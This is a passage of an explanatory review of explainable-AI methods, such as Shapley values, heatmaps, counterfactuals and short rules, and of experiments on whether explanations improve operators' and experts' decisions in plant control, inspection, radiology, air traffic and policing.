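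Training in data science does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves. It cites research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

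An operator can read two bars in a few seconds, but twenty take much longer. The calculation can also be slow, because exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of present and absent inputs, or 4 scores for two inputs and more than a million (2²⁰) for twenty. Software therefore uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model, or estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

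### Heatmaps

A heatmap uses colour to show the attribution value for each pixel of an image or each moment of a recording. One method blanks out each small region in turn and records how far the model's output falls. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change at each point, or trace the output backwards through the layers of a neural network.

Suppose a larger version of the plant-alarm model takes the whole pressure trace for the past hour as input, and the heatmap colours the last six minutes red. This shows the operator where to look, but not which feature of those six minutes mattered. It could have been the pressure level, the speed of the rise or a brief dip. The operator therefore has to examine the trace as well as the colours.

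Some people look only at the highlighting in an explanation and ignore the data it highlights. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves with coloured regions and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each curve. The classification depended on whether the important region contained a peak or a valley, which the colours did not show. When asked afterwards what pattern the AI used, 23 people described only the highlighting.

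### Counterfactuals and what-if curves

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A program searches for the smallest such change. In the plant-alarm model, returning pressure to normal lowers the score from 60 to 20, and returning temperature to normal instead lowers it to 30. Both scores are below the alarm threshold of 50, so either change clears the alarm.

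An operator can read a counterfactual quickly, but several are often equally valid, and the program has to choose which to show. If it shows only "with normal temperature there would be no alarm", the operator may conclude that temperature was the main reason, although pressure has the larger Shapley value. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, observed this mistake when they interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model for credit-limit applications. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest change were the most important for the original prediction.

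A counterfactual can also describe a state the plant cannot reach. In a sealed vessel, pressure and temperature rise and fall together, so an operator may be unable to return one to normal while the other stays high. The search program will produce such a state unless its designers build in the relationship between the readings.

A what-if curve (formally, an individual conditional expectation curve) shows how the output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. This evening, raising the temperature from normal to high takes the score from 30 to 60. On an evening with normal pressure, the same rise would take it only from 10 to 20. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people, all of whom assumed that one applicant's curve would also hold for others. A plant operator who made the same assumption would expect a 30-point rise every time. The interviewees also used a curve's steepness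 or shape to judge how much an input had contributed to the current prediction, which the curve does not show.

The operator still has to work out what to do. The Shapley values divide up the score, and the counterfactual gives readings that would have kept it below 50. Neither shows whether to cut the feed, increase the coolant or open a vent, because the model contains no information about what those actions do. Disconnecting the thermometer so that it reads normal would satisfy the counterfactual and stop the alarm, but the reactor would continue to heat up.

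### Similar past cases

For this kind of explanation, a program compares the current readings with stored records, finds the closest match and shows what happened then. The operator might learn that both readings were also high on a day in March, when a coolant valve had stuck. The Swedish pulp-mill operators already search their records like this when nothing else explains a problem.

*Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that attributions, curves and logical rules require numeracy and skill in reading graphs, whereas people can easily relate to examples. But a past case takes time to check, because the operator has to compare it with the current situation as well as read its outcome. An operator under pressure may skip the comparison and assume that the current problem has the same cause.

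Similarity also depends on what the records contain. If nobody recorded that fitters were working on the coolant line in March, the program will match the two days on pressure and temperature and miss the important difference. For a rare fault there may be no close match, and a program that always displays the nearest case will show a poor match. A neural network does not usually look up old cases to produce its output, so a matching case shows what happened in similar conditions but may reveal little about the model's calculation.

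### Short rules

A program can find a short rule by searching for a few conditions that nearly always lead to the same output, or by fitting a small decision tree to the outputs of a more complicated model. For the plant alarm, the rule is "if pressure and temperature are both high, the alarm sounds". This rule shows the combined effect of pressure and temperature, which the two Shapley values do not show.

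People tend to assume that such a rule also means the alarm will stay silent when its conditions aren't met. That is true of the two-reading model. But suppose engineers add coolant flow as a third input, and very low flow triggers the alarm by itself. The rule about pressure and temperature is still correct, yet an operator who took normal pressure as proof of a low score would be wrong.

Longer rules take more time to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. It also cites studies in which rules and examples led people to rely on predictions even when the predictions were wrong. A rule that a program has fitted to another model can also be false for the case on the screen while looking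 as precise as a true one.

### One-sentence reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the two main ways software can produce a written explanation. The software can put an attribution into words, typically by inserting the largest contributions into a template, or a language model can write its own reason for its answer. An explanation made from an attribution has all the attribution's faults, while a self-written reason may be unrelated to the calculation that produced the answer.

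A template might produce "The alarm sounded mainly because pressure is high." An operator can read this in two or three seconds but will probably infer that high pressure alone is enough to set off the alarm, when it scores only 30. A slightly longer sentence avoids this mistake: "The alarm sounded because pressure and temperature are both high, and neither alone would have triggered it." This combines the rule with the counterfactual and leaves out the points, which the operator does not need.

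*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its faithfulness. An operator could find "rising pressure indicates a blocked outlet" highly plausible even if the model has no data about the outlet.

### Confidence and uncertainty displays

Many models calculate a score for each possible answer, and software can convert that score to a percentage and display it as confidence. Operators can read this percentage quickly, but it shows only the model's confidence in an answer, not the reasons for the answer.

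The plant alarm's risk score of 60 is a position on a scale that the designers chose, though it is easy to mistake for a 60 per cent chance of an accident. Even a genuine confidence percentage needs to be checked against outcomes, as weather forecasts are. If only half of the alarms displayed at 80 per cent are real, the display is badly calibrated.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), participants judged alerts with and without Shapley values. Apart from the case data, they relied most on the model's confidence score. The paper calls this potentially alarming, because raw confidence scores often don't match how often the predicted outcome actually occurs. A model can also give high confidence scores under conditions that were absent from its training data, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

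A display can also show why the model is uncertain. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a language model to check factual claims and generated explanations of where two source documents agreed or conflicted and how this affected the model's certainty. In a control room, the equivalent might be "confidence is low because the two thermometers disagree". The operator would then know to check the thermometers, which they couldn't learn from "confidence 55 per cent" alone.

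### Faithfulness and stability

The deletion test estimates an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it reflects what produced the output, by replacing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest:

drop in score = score with all the inputs − score after replacing the top-ranked inputs with neutral values

For the plant alarm, replacing pressure with its normal value lowers the score from 60 to 20, a drop of 40. Replacing temperature lowers it from 60 to 30, a drop of 30. The larger drop for pressure supports an explanation that ranks pressure first. When there are many inputs, researchers remove them in ranked order and check whether the score falls faster than when they remove inputs at random.

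The test cannot distinguish SHAP's 30 and 20 from the second LIME formula's 40 and 30, because both rank pressure first and so both pass. Replacing one reading can also create a combination that never occurs in a real reactor, and a model's response to such data is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Baer and colleagues note that the results of such tests depend on how researchers alter the inputs, and that different versions can disagree.

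Stability means that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the explanation. Suppose the plant-alarm model classifies pressure above 8 bar as high. At 8.01 bar, the Shapley values are 30 for pressure and 20 for temperature. At 7.99 bar, the score is only 20, and the values are 0 for pressure and 10 for temperature. Sensor noise could move the reading back and forth across 8 bar, changing the displayed reasons each time. The explanation is faithful here because the model's score also jumps. An engineer would have to fix the model, perhaps by making the score rise gradually with pressure.

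It is worse when the reasons change but the output does not. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely affecting the prediction. This matters even if nobody is attacking the plant, because it shows that an attribution can be only loosely tied to the output. An operator who sees the main reason switch from pressure to temperature may think the reactor has changed.

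A correct recommendation can therefore come with a wrong explanation. Suppose the cooling has failed and the system correctly raises an alarm, but an unfaithful explanation attributes the alarm to a flow meter that didn't affect the score. The operator checks the flow meter, finds it working normally, and dismisses the alarm.

If a reactor's thermometer reads high after cleaning, the model may raise a false alarm, and a faithful explanation will attribute part of the score to temperature. That explanation is useful to an operator who knows about the thermometer, but misleading to one who concludes that the reactor is hot. Baer and colleagues make the same distinction between being right about the model and being right about the task.

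### What people understand from different explanations

Researchers test comprehension by asking people to predict the model's output (forward simulation) or to find a change to the input that would alter that output (one kind of counterfactual simulation). They can also ask questions that the explanation cannot answer, to see whether people notice.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared decision trees with lists of weights, which people multiply by the input values and add up. The 340 online participants studied two neural networks, one classifying mushrooms and the other wines, from six attributes. Each person saw trees, weights or a mixture. They made 40 predictions with feedback, then tried 40 times to change the network's answer by altering one attribute. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. It agreed with the network in 90 per cent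 of cases. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the predictions.

| Task | Decision tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mushroom network, explanation visible | 78.7 per cent | 65.6 per cent |
| Predicting the wine network, explanation hidden | 63.9 per cent | 72.3 per cent |
| Changing the wine network's answer | 26.8 per cent | 43.6 per cent |

People using trees did much worse when the tree was hidden, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. This suggests that people absorb weights more easily and need to keep a tree in view. Rawshan and colleagues think the tree did well on the mushroom data partly because the relationships in that data were less linear, as they are in the plant-alarm model. Everyone found it hard to change the model's answer, which is a concern because operators usually want to know how to change something.

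These scores overstate how well both formats work, because the analysis excludes another 300 people who failed what Rawshan and colleagues describe as a straightforward comprehension screening. Nearly half of those who took this basic test of how to read the display failed it, and a plant cannot exclude half of its operators.

The heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues shows how much an explanation's correctness matters. They simulated the AI so they knew exactly which part of each curve determined the answer, then shifted the highlighting away from that part by a set amount. Participants had twenty practice trials with feedback and twenty test trials without it.

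| Overlap between the highlighting and the true region | Mean accuracy in predicting the AI |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent |

Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so participants learned almost nothing from the two least correct versions. The comparison between the 100 and 85 per cent versions was inconclusive. Even among the 51 people who saw perfect highlighting, only 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the test cases correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Many of the others stayed near chance. About a third of all participants reported a technical background. Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

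An explanation may help someone with the current case without teaching them how the model behaves. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation, and others saw importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual giving a range of values. In the plant, a range would be "any pressure below 8 bar" and a single value "7.6 bar". When participants could see the AI's prediction, only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. When they later had to guess what the AI would predict, none of the explanations made a detectable difference. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the study does not establish that ranges are better than single counterfactuals, although Röber and colleagues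 describe ranges as superior.

People are worst at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In a second study, Xuan and colleagues tested 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. For some questions, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who saw only an attribution and a brief note about it answered 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones. For what-if curves, participants recognised 16.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

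Giving people more explanations does not solve this by itself. The nine interviewees also saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a what-if curve side by side, which together answered every question. But they tended to pick a favourite, use it even for questions it could not answer, and treat apparent agreement from the others as confirmation. In the larger study, a chat assistant that pointed out what the explanation could not answer raised recognition to 49.7 per cent for attributions and 34.3 per cent for curves. When it also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, the figures rose to 65.7 and 60.6 per cent. A permanent line under the plant alarm's bars, such as "these points do not show what would happen if a reading changed", would be a simple way to apply the same idea, but these experiments did not test one.

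### What people like and what they can use

The participants in *EUCA* all grasped the idea of feature attribution intuitively, and many ranked it highly, including some who misread it as causal. Ratings can even fall when comprehension improves, so a designer who relied on them might remove a useful warning. When Xuan and colleagues' assistant warned people about the limits of an attribution, their overall accuracy rose from 49.3 to 61.5 per cent, but they rated the explanation as less detailed than people who got no warning did.

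People's sense that they understand an AI is similarly unreliable. Groups shown heatmaps with 70 and 55 per cent overlap made predictions that were barely better than guessing, yet 40 and 37 per cent of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among people shown perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. Their ratings of their own understanding were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the explanation was flawed.

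This limits what small preference studies can establish. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople gave higher ratings when text accompanied a SHAP chart, and the highest when the text suited their background. But the study had seven participants, some of them doctors, and measured how well they thought they understood. Warren and colleagues' 208 participants said the underlying documents were the most useful information, whichever explanation they saw. This finding also concerns what people valued, but it fits operators' habit of checking the plant's own data first.

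Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to over-interpret explanations that were easy to understand, and were overconfident when they did. A simple display can make an operator confident enough to stop asking what is missing. How an explanation affects decisions needs to be tested separately, ideally against a meaningless "placebo" explanation, as in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020).

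### Models that people can read directly

The plant-alarm model needs none of these methods. Its table of four scores is the whole model, so an operator with the table on a card beside the screen can answer "why", "why not" and "what if" without further explanation. The card is completely faithful because it shows the model itself, not an approximation. It is also stable and takes no computation, and the operator can learn it before the alarm sounds.

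There is some evidence that people use readable models better. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* cites research in which people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with a diagram of causes and effects that users could adjust. Participants changed inputs that could not affect the result an average of 5.68 times with SHAP and 3.00 times with the diagram, which suggests that the diagram gave them a better idea of which inputs mattered.

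The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Theis and colleagues note that developers keep models interpretable by restricting their complexity, and a model that can hold only a few conditions may miss a fault as serious as a runaway reaction if it shows up as a faint pattern across fifty sensors. Models also become harder to read as they grow. A decision tree with three questions fits on a card, but one with three hundred is in practice as opaque as a neural network, even though every question can be inspected. Many of Rawshan and colleagues' participants failed to work out how to change even a small tree's answer.

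A plant's engineers can measure how much accuracy they would lose by using a small decision tree instead of a neural network. They can train both on the same records and compare their misses and false alarms, taking into account the consequences of each. If the two perform equally well, the tree is the better choice for an operator with two minutes. If the network catches faults that the tree misses, the plant has a reason to accept a less transparent model. It should then be wary of displaying the tree as an explanation of the network, because the two would disagree about the faults that the plant chose the network to catch.

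## Do explanations improve decisions in safety-critical work?

People can understand an explanation and still make the same decisions as before. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to score decisions made with advice and explanations, and compare them with decisions made with advice but no explanations. Suppose a reactor operator is right in 68 per cent of simulated cases when working alone, 74 per cent with a recommender's advice, and 78 per cent with advice and explanations. The advice has added six points and the explanations four. Researchers who compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of ten points, but would not know how much of it came from the explanations.

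### Pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g ≈ (average score in one condition − average score in the other) / standard deviation of the scores

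People working with AI did better than people working alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by about 0.23 standard deviations. For example, an operator might improve to 74 per cent with the help of a recommender that would have scored 80 per cent by itself. Combinations tended to do better than both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was better.

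These results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without AI explanations. This comparison is indirect, because the two groups of experiments may also have differed in their tasks, their participants or the quality of the AI.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled more direct comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no AI, but on average no better than people who saw only the AI's predictions, so the improvement seems to have come from the advice.

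An average effect near zero may hide explanations that help in one kind of work and do harm in another. It may also be weak evidence about experienced operators. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and finds that most used laypeople or oversimplified tasks. Studies of experts doing realistic work had other weaknesses, such as comparing experts who had explained AI only with experts working alone.

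### Visual inspection

Senoner and colleagues designed two experiments to avoid these problems. In 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. In 2024, radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant that the AI had flagged a possible problem. About half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the image regions that led to the score. The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

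They measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, which gives the few defective items as much weight as the many sound ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sound items passed + share of defective items caught)

The numbers of wrong predictions in the table follow from the AI's published accuracy.

| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 113 |
| Average experience | 13.8 years | 13.5 years |
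| Images each person judged | 200, of which 28 showed defects | 50, of which 7 showed lesions |
| Wrong predictions by the AI | 5 (2 misses, 3 false alarms) | 5 (2 misses, 3 false alarms) |
| Balanced accuracy, AI alone | 95.6 per cent | 82.2 per cent |
| Balanced accuracy, people with the score | 88.6 per cent | 79.1 per cent |
| Balanced accuracy, people with the score and heatmap | 96.3 per cent | 83.8 per cent |
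| Right predictions followed, without and with heatmap | 93.5 and 98.6 per cent | 72.4 and 82.1 per cent |
| Wrong predictions overruled, without and with heatmap | 86.4 and 96.9 per cent | 57.7 and 50.8 per cent |

The heatmap raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 12), a large effect of about one standard deviation. It raised the radiologists' accuracy by 4.7 points (interval about 1 to 8), or roughly half a standard deviation. Neither group took longer to decide with the heatmap.

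In the factory, workers who saw only the score each made about 13 mistakes in 200 images, while those who also saw the heatmap made about 3. Nearly all of this improvement came from following correct advice. Workers with only the score overruled about 13 correct predictions each, compared with about 3 for those with the heatmap. The groups differed much less on the AI's five errors, of which workers overruled an average of 4.3 with only the score and 4.8 with the heatmap.

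The published percentages also imply that the workers without heatmaps missed about 111 defects in total, at least 96 of which the AI had flagged. A low score indicates that something may be wrong with a board, but without a heatmap to show where to look, the worker has to find the problem among dozens of components in about ten seconds.

Workers with heatmaps caught 93.0 per cent of the defects, about the same as the AI alone (92.9 per cent), but 19 of the 26 had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI. No group worked without AI, so the experiment could not measure how much the AI itself contributed.

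The radiologists had less to gain in finding lesions. They caught 90.4 per cent with or without the heatmap, whereas the AI alone caught 71.4 per cent. The heatmap reduced their false alarms from about 14 to about 10 among 43 healthy patients, which would spare some patients an unnecessary scan.

But radiologists with the heatmap overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and with only five wrong predictions per person it could be due to chance. Either way, only the factory experiment supports their general conclusion that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong advice.

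Other medical studies have found smaller effects. Senoner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, in which explanations improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over AI predictions alone. Participants also saw a deliberately biased AI, which may have lowered their trust in the explanations generally.

### Anomaly diagnosis

Diagnosing an anomaly requires identifying what has gone wrong, which can be harder than deciding whether an item is faulty. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of thirty people an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy that recommended diagnoses. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without, and the researchers recorded how many anomalies each participant diagnosed correctly and how long they took.

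People performed better in the sessions with explanations. They also reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers. Everyone worked both with and without explanations, so differences in ability between people could not produce this result. This makes the sample of thirty more informative than if it had been split into two groups.

Explanations raised people's trust in the agent. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. With about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could have missed a real difference in trust. Still, if trust rises after a plant adds explanations, that is no reason to assume that its operators have become better at recognising an inaccurate agent.

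### Process control rooms

The experiment closest to the reactor example used a simulated formaldehyde plant (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*). The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for every alarm, and a group of 25 also had an AI system that identified the fault, warned of its likely consequences and recommended actions.

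The system combines two models. A dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities and possible actions, forecasts the state of the plant for the next ten minutes and looks for the most useful action. It can recommend only a range of values, so a second model, trained by trial and reward, suggests a specific value, which the system discards if it falls outside the range. For example, when the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second model suggested 5.6.

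In each of three scenarios, the researchers measured how quickly participants reacted and brought the plant back under control. The group with AI support did better in the first two, which involved falling pressure in the tank. In the third, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating while a field operator repaired a fault, and the groups did not differ significantly.

AI support may have reduced participants' situation awareness. Participants with AI support scored lower when the researchers questioned them during the scenarios, particularly on monitoring the plant and on intervening. Yet the groups rated their own awareness similarly after each scenario, so those with AI support may have lost some of their up-to-date understanding of the plant without noticing. Bainbridge warned that operators need this understanding when they take over.

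The results for workload were also mixed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the system can reduce workload, but overall scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly. Participants with AI support reported less frustration. Their heart rates were also slightly lower, but this difference was borderline significant.

These results don't show what explanations contributed, because everyone who received the recommended action also received the diagnosis and the warning. The experiment therefore compares a whole support system with ordinary procedures. An older experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) has the same limitation. In it, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant, and a support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent.

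The formaldehyde experiment also could not reveal over-reliance. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from what is evidently the same experiment. They treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and judged participants partly by how closely they followed the suggestions. When the advice is always right, participants do best by following it, and checking each suggestion only slows them down.

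In the abstract of the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the researchers report that situation awareness increased, but in the introduction they warn that the system may reduce it and lead to over-reliance. The lower scores during the scenarios fit the warning better.

### Air traffic control

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 21 people at a French aviation school used a program that proposes how to resolve conflicts between aircraft, which controllers must keep a safe distance apart. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years of operational experience, most of them now instructors. The other ten were students about to finish their training.

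The program is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines possible sets of flight paths and mostly keeps the best ones. It ranks solutions higher if they have no conflicts, short routes and few changes of direction. A plain display showed the chosen solution, the order in which to give the instructions, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. The other display was a heatmap of the alternatives the program had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could fly and stay more than 7 nautical miles from the others, and red areas showed where it could not.

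Unlike the factory heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that affected a score, this one shows what would happen if the controller chose a different path. A controller who would have turned an aircraft left can see whether that would have been safe. The heatmap therefore gives information about the traffic as well as a reason for the program's choice.

Cartocci and colleagues measured workload from brain activity and asked participants about the tool after they had used each display. The analysis covers one scenario with each display, after a practice scenario.

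| Outcome | Effect of the heatmap | p-value | Share of total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, by EEG | Lower | 0.034 | 1.6 per cent |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 | 7.2 per cent |
| Acceptance, by EEG | No significant difference | 0.070 | – |
| Expected effect on own work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 | 0.3 per cent |

The two significant results are fragile because testing four outcomes raises the chance of at least one false positive. A standard correction would require p-values below 0.0125. Most of the variation in workload came from differences between people, which is partly why the heatmap accounts for so little of it. EEG readings also don't show why effort was lower, and participants may have examined the solution less closely.

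Expertise had a clearer effect on attitudes. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to improve their work more, whichever display they had seen. In interviews, the experts ultimately favoured the plain display. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide important information and hold their attention for too long. Participants thought the heatmap was more useful for training and planning, when there is time to study it.

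It is not known whether controllers made better decisions. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how quickly or accurately controllers resolved conflicts, or how many errors they made. They also do not describe any condition in which the program's advice was wrong. They suggest that heatmaps could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions. The experiment provides no evidence for either, though it does show that people can become more willing to use a system.

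### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use past crime records and other data to recommend where to send patrols. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested such recommendations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes from earlier investigations and picked a location on a map. They then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision, all within three minutes.

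Some participants received no explanation, and others received one as text, graphics or both. The explanations gave the weight of each factor (such as past crimes or the day of the week), the AI's confidence, the reasons for its uncertainty and whether a similar case existed.

The AI was wrong in four of the eight rounds. The researchers designed the rounds so that the notes pointed to the correct location in five, and either the notes or the AI did in seven. Someone who always knew which source to believe would have made seven correct decisions. The officers averaged about four, as many as they would have got by always following the AI, and the laypeople averaged about three.

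No type of explanation significantly improved the laypeople's decisions about when to follow the AI. They found graphics, alone or with text, more useful than no explanation, but their trust did not differ significantly. Twelve of them reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that combining text with graphics raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw the combined explanation rated their trust at 61 on average, compared with 41 for the other officers. But if the 12 officers were evenly divided, only three saw the combined explanation, and the paper reports no significance test. The difference may just mean that those three officers happened to be more trusting. The results for laypeople are firmer evidence that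 people can value an explanation without deciding better.

One officer doubted that explanations could make such a system trustworthy. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on their records may keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods. An explanation can correctly state that past crimes account for 45 per cent of a recommendation without showing whether the records represent crime accurately.

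### Why the results disagree

These studies differ in several ways at once, so none of them can show why explanations helped in some settings but not in others. The table compares four of them on the points that seem most relevant.

| Work | How often the advice was wrong | What people could check the explanation against | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 5 of 200 images | The board, and a picture of a faultless one | Large improvement |
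| Chest X-rays | 5 of 50 images | The X-ray, which needs interpretation | Fewer false alarms, no more lesions found |
| Air traffic | No wrong advice described | The positions and paths of the aircraft | Not measured |
| Police patrols | 4 of 8 rounds | Brief notes that were themselves often wrong | No detectable improvement |

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such results are mixed because an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the AI's answer is correct. An explanation can describe the model's reasoning accurately and in plain language without helping them do this.

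The circuit-board task fits their account well. A heatmap directs the worker to one component, which the worker compares with the same component on the reference picture. If the component is missing, the AI is right. On an X-ray, the heatmap directs the radiologist to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to judge whether it is a lesion. In the policing experiment, nobody could check in three minutes whether the day of the week should have a weight of 25 per cent, or learn from that weight whether a crime was likely.

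At the reactor, an operator can check the explanation "coolant flow has fallen by a third in ten minutes" against the flow meter, and a normal reading would be a reason to doubt the recommendation. "Pressure contributed 30 points" is hard to verify because the points exist only inside the model, although this explanation gives at least as much detail about the model.

An operator can verify an explanation and still accept a wrong recommendation. For example, an accurate statement about coolant flow does not establish that cutting the feed is the right response, but an operator who confirms the reading may accept the action too. Checking the explanation must also be quicker than solving the problem from scratch, or an operator with two minutes will do neither properly.

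#### Task knowledge

There is only weak evidence that explanations help people who know the task more than those who don't, though we would expect this if people need to check them. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board experiment with crowd workers, the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it is not evidence that experience mattered. Both groups had the reference picture, which may have given them most of the knowledge they needed.

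Expertise did not detectably change the effect of explanations in the air traffic or policing experiments either, but both had too few experts to detect anything except a very large difference. Expertise probably matters more when the explanation points to something that needs interpretation. A crowd worker can see that a component is missing, but would not know how to interpret a shadow on a lung. Similarly, a trainee can read a flow meter as well as a veteran, but may not know that the flow always dips when the next unit starts up.

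Explanations may also be less useful to experts. Cartocci and colleagues cite a study by Fennedy and colleagues in which explanations were most valuable to controllers who had to document a decision or whose judgement conflicted with the advice. When controllers agreed with the advice, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to their workload. An experiment in which experts and the AI usually agree may therefore show little benefit, even if explanations help when they disagree.

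#### How often the advice is wrong

Explanations can improve accuracy by getting people to follow right advice more often, even if they do nothing to help people reject wrong advice. For a decision between two options, if e is the share of advice that is wrong,

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × change in right advice followed + e × change in wrong advice rejected

For the radiologists, this comes to 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The first term is much larger because the AI was usually right, so an explanation that only made advice more persuasive would also look successful in such an experiment. This was less likely in the policing experiment, because someone who always followed the AI would have been right in only four of the eight rounds.

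The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice. With the radiologists' percentages, the explanation would be worth having only if

0.9 × 9.7 > k × 0.1 × 6.9

which means k must be below about 13. The example is only an illustration, because the drop of 6.9 points may be due to chance and the radiologists missed no more lesions with the heatmap. But many failures in a chemical plant cost far more than 13 unnecessary checks. An explanation could raise an operator's accuracy in a simulator and still make the plant more dangerous.

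#### Attitudes and decisions

Some of the disagreement disappears when attitudes are separated from decisions. The air traffic study found greater willingness to use the tool, and the policing study found that laypeople considered some explanations more useful, but neither result shows that decisions improved. In the anomaly-diagnosis experiment, trust and performance rose together, but trust did not vary with the agent's accuracy, so it is a poor substitute for measuring performance.

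Among the studies that scored decisions and compared advice with and without explanations, the inspection and anomaly-diagnosis experiments found improvements, but the policing experiment did not. These results are more encouraging than the average from the 2022 meta-analysis, but the experiments are few, and two of the successes come from the same research team using the same kind of explanation.

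### Small samples and simulators

Experienced operators are scarce and busy. The 48 factory workers came from the entire available workforce of one shift, and Cartocci and colleagues describe air traffic controllers as notoriously hard to recruit. A small sample can reveal a large effect, as the factory experiment did, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. Mehrotra and colleagues calculated that they needed about 179 laypeople to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between four types of explanation. The study of twelve officers could have detected only a very large difference.

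The number of people also matters less when they all judge the same few errors. The 26 factory workers with heatmaps had 130 opportunities to overrule a wrong prediction, but these involved just five images. The result is good evidence of how such workers respond to those five errors, but much weaker evidence about errors in general, because a sixth image with an unusual fault might have misled nearly everyone.

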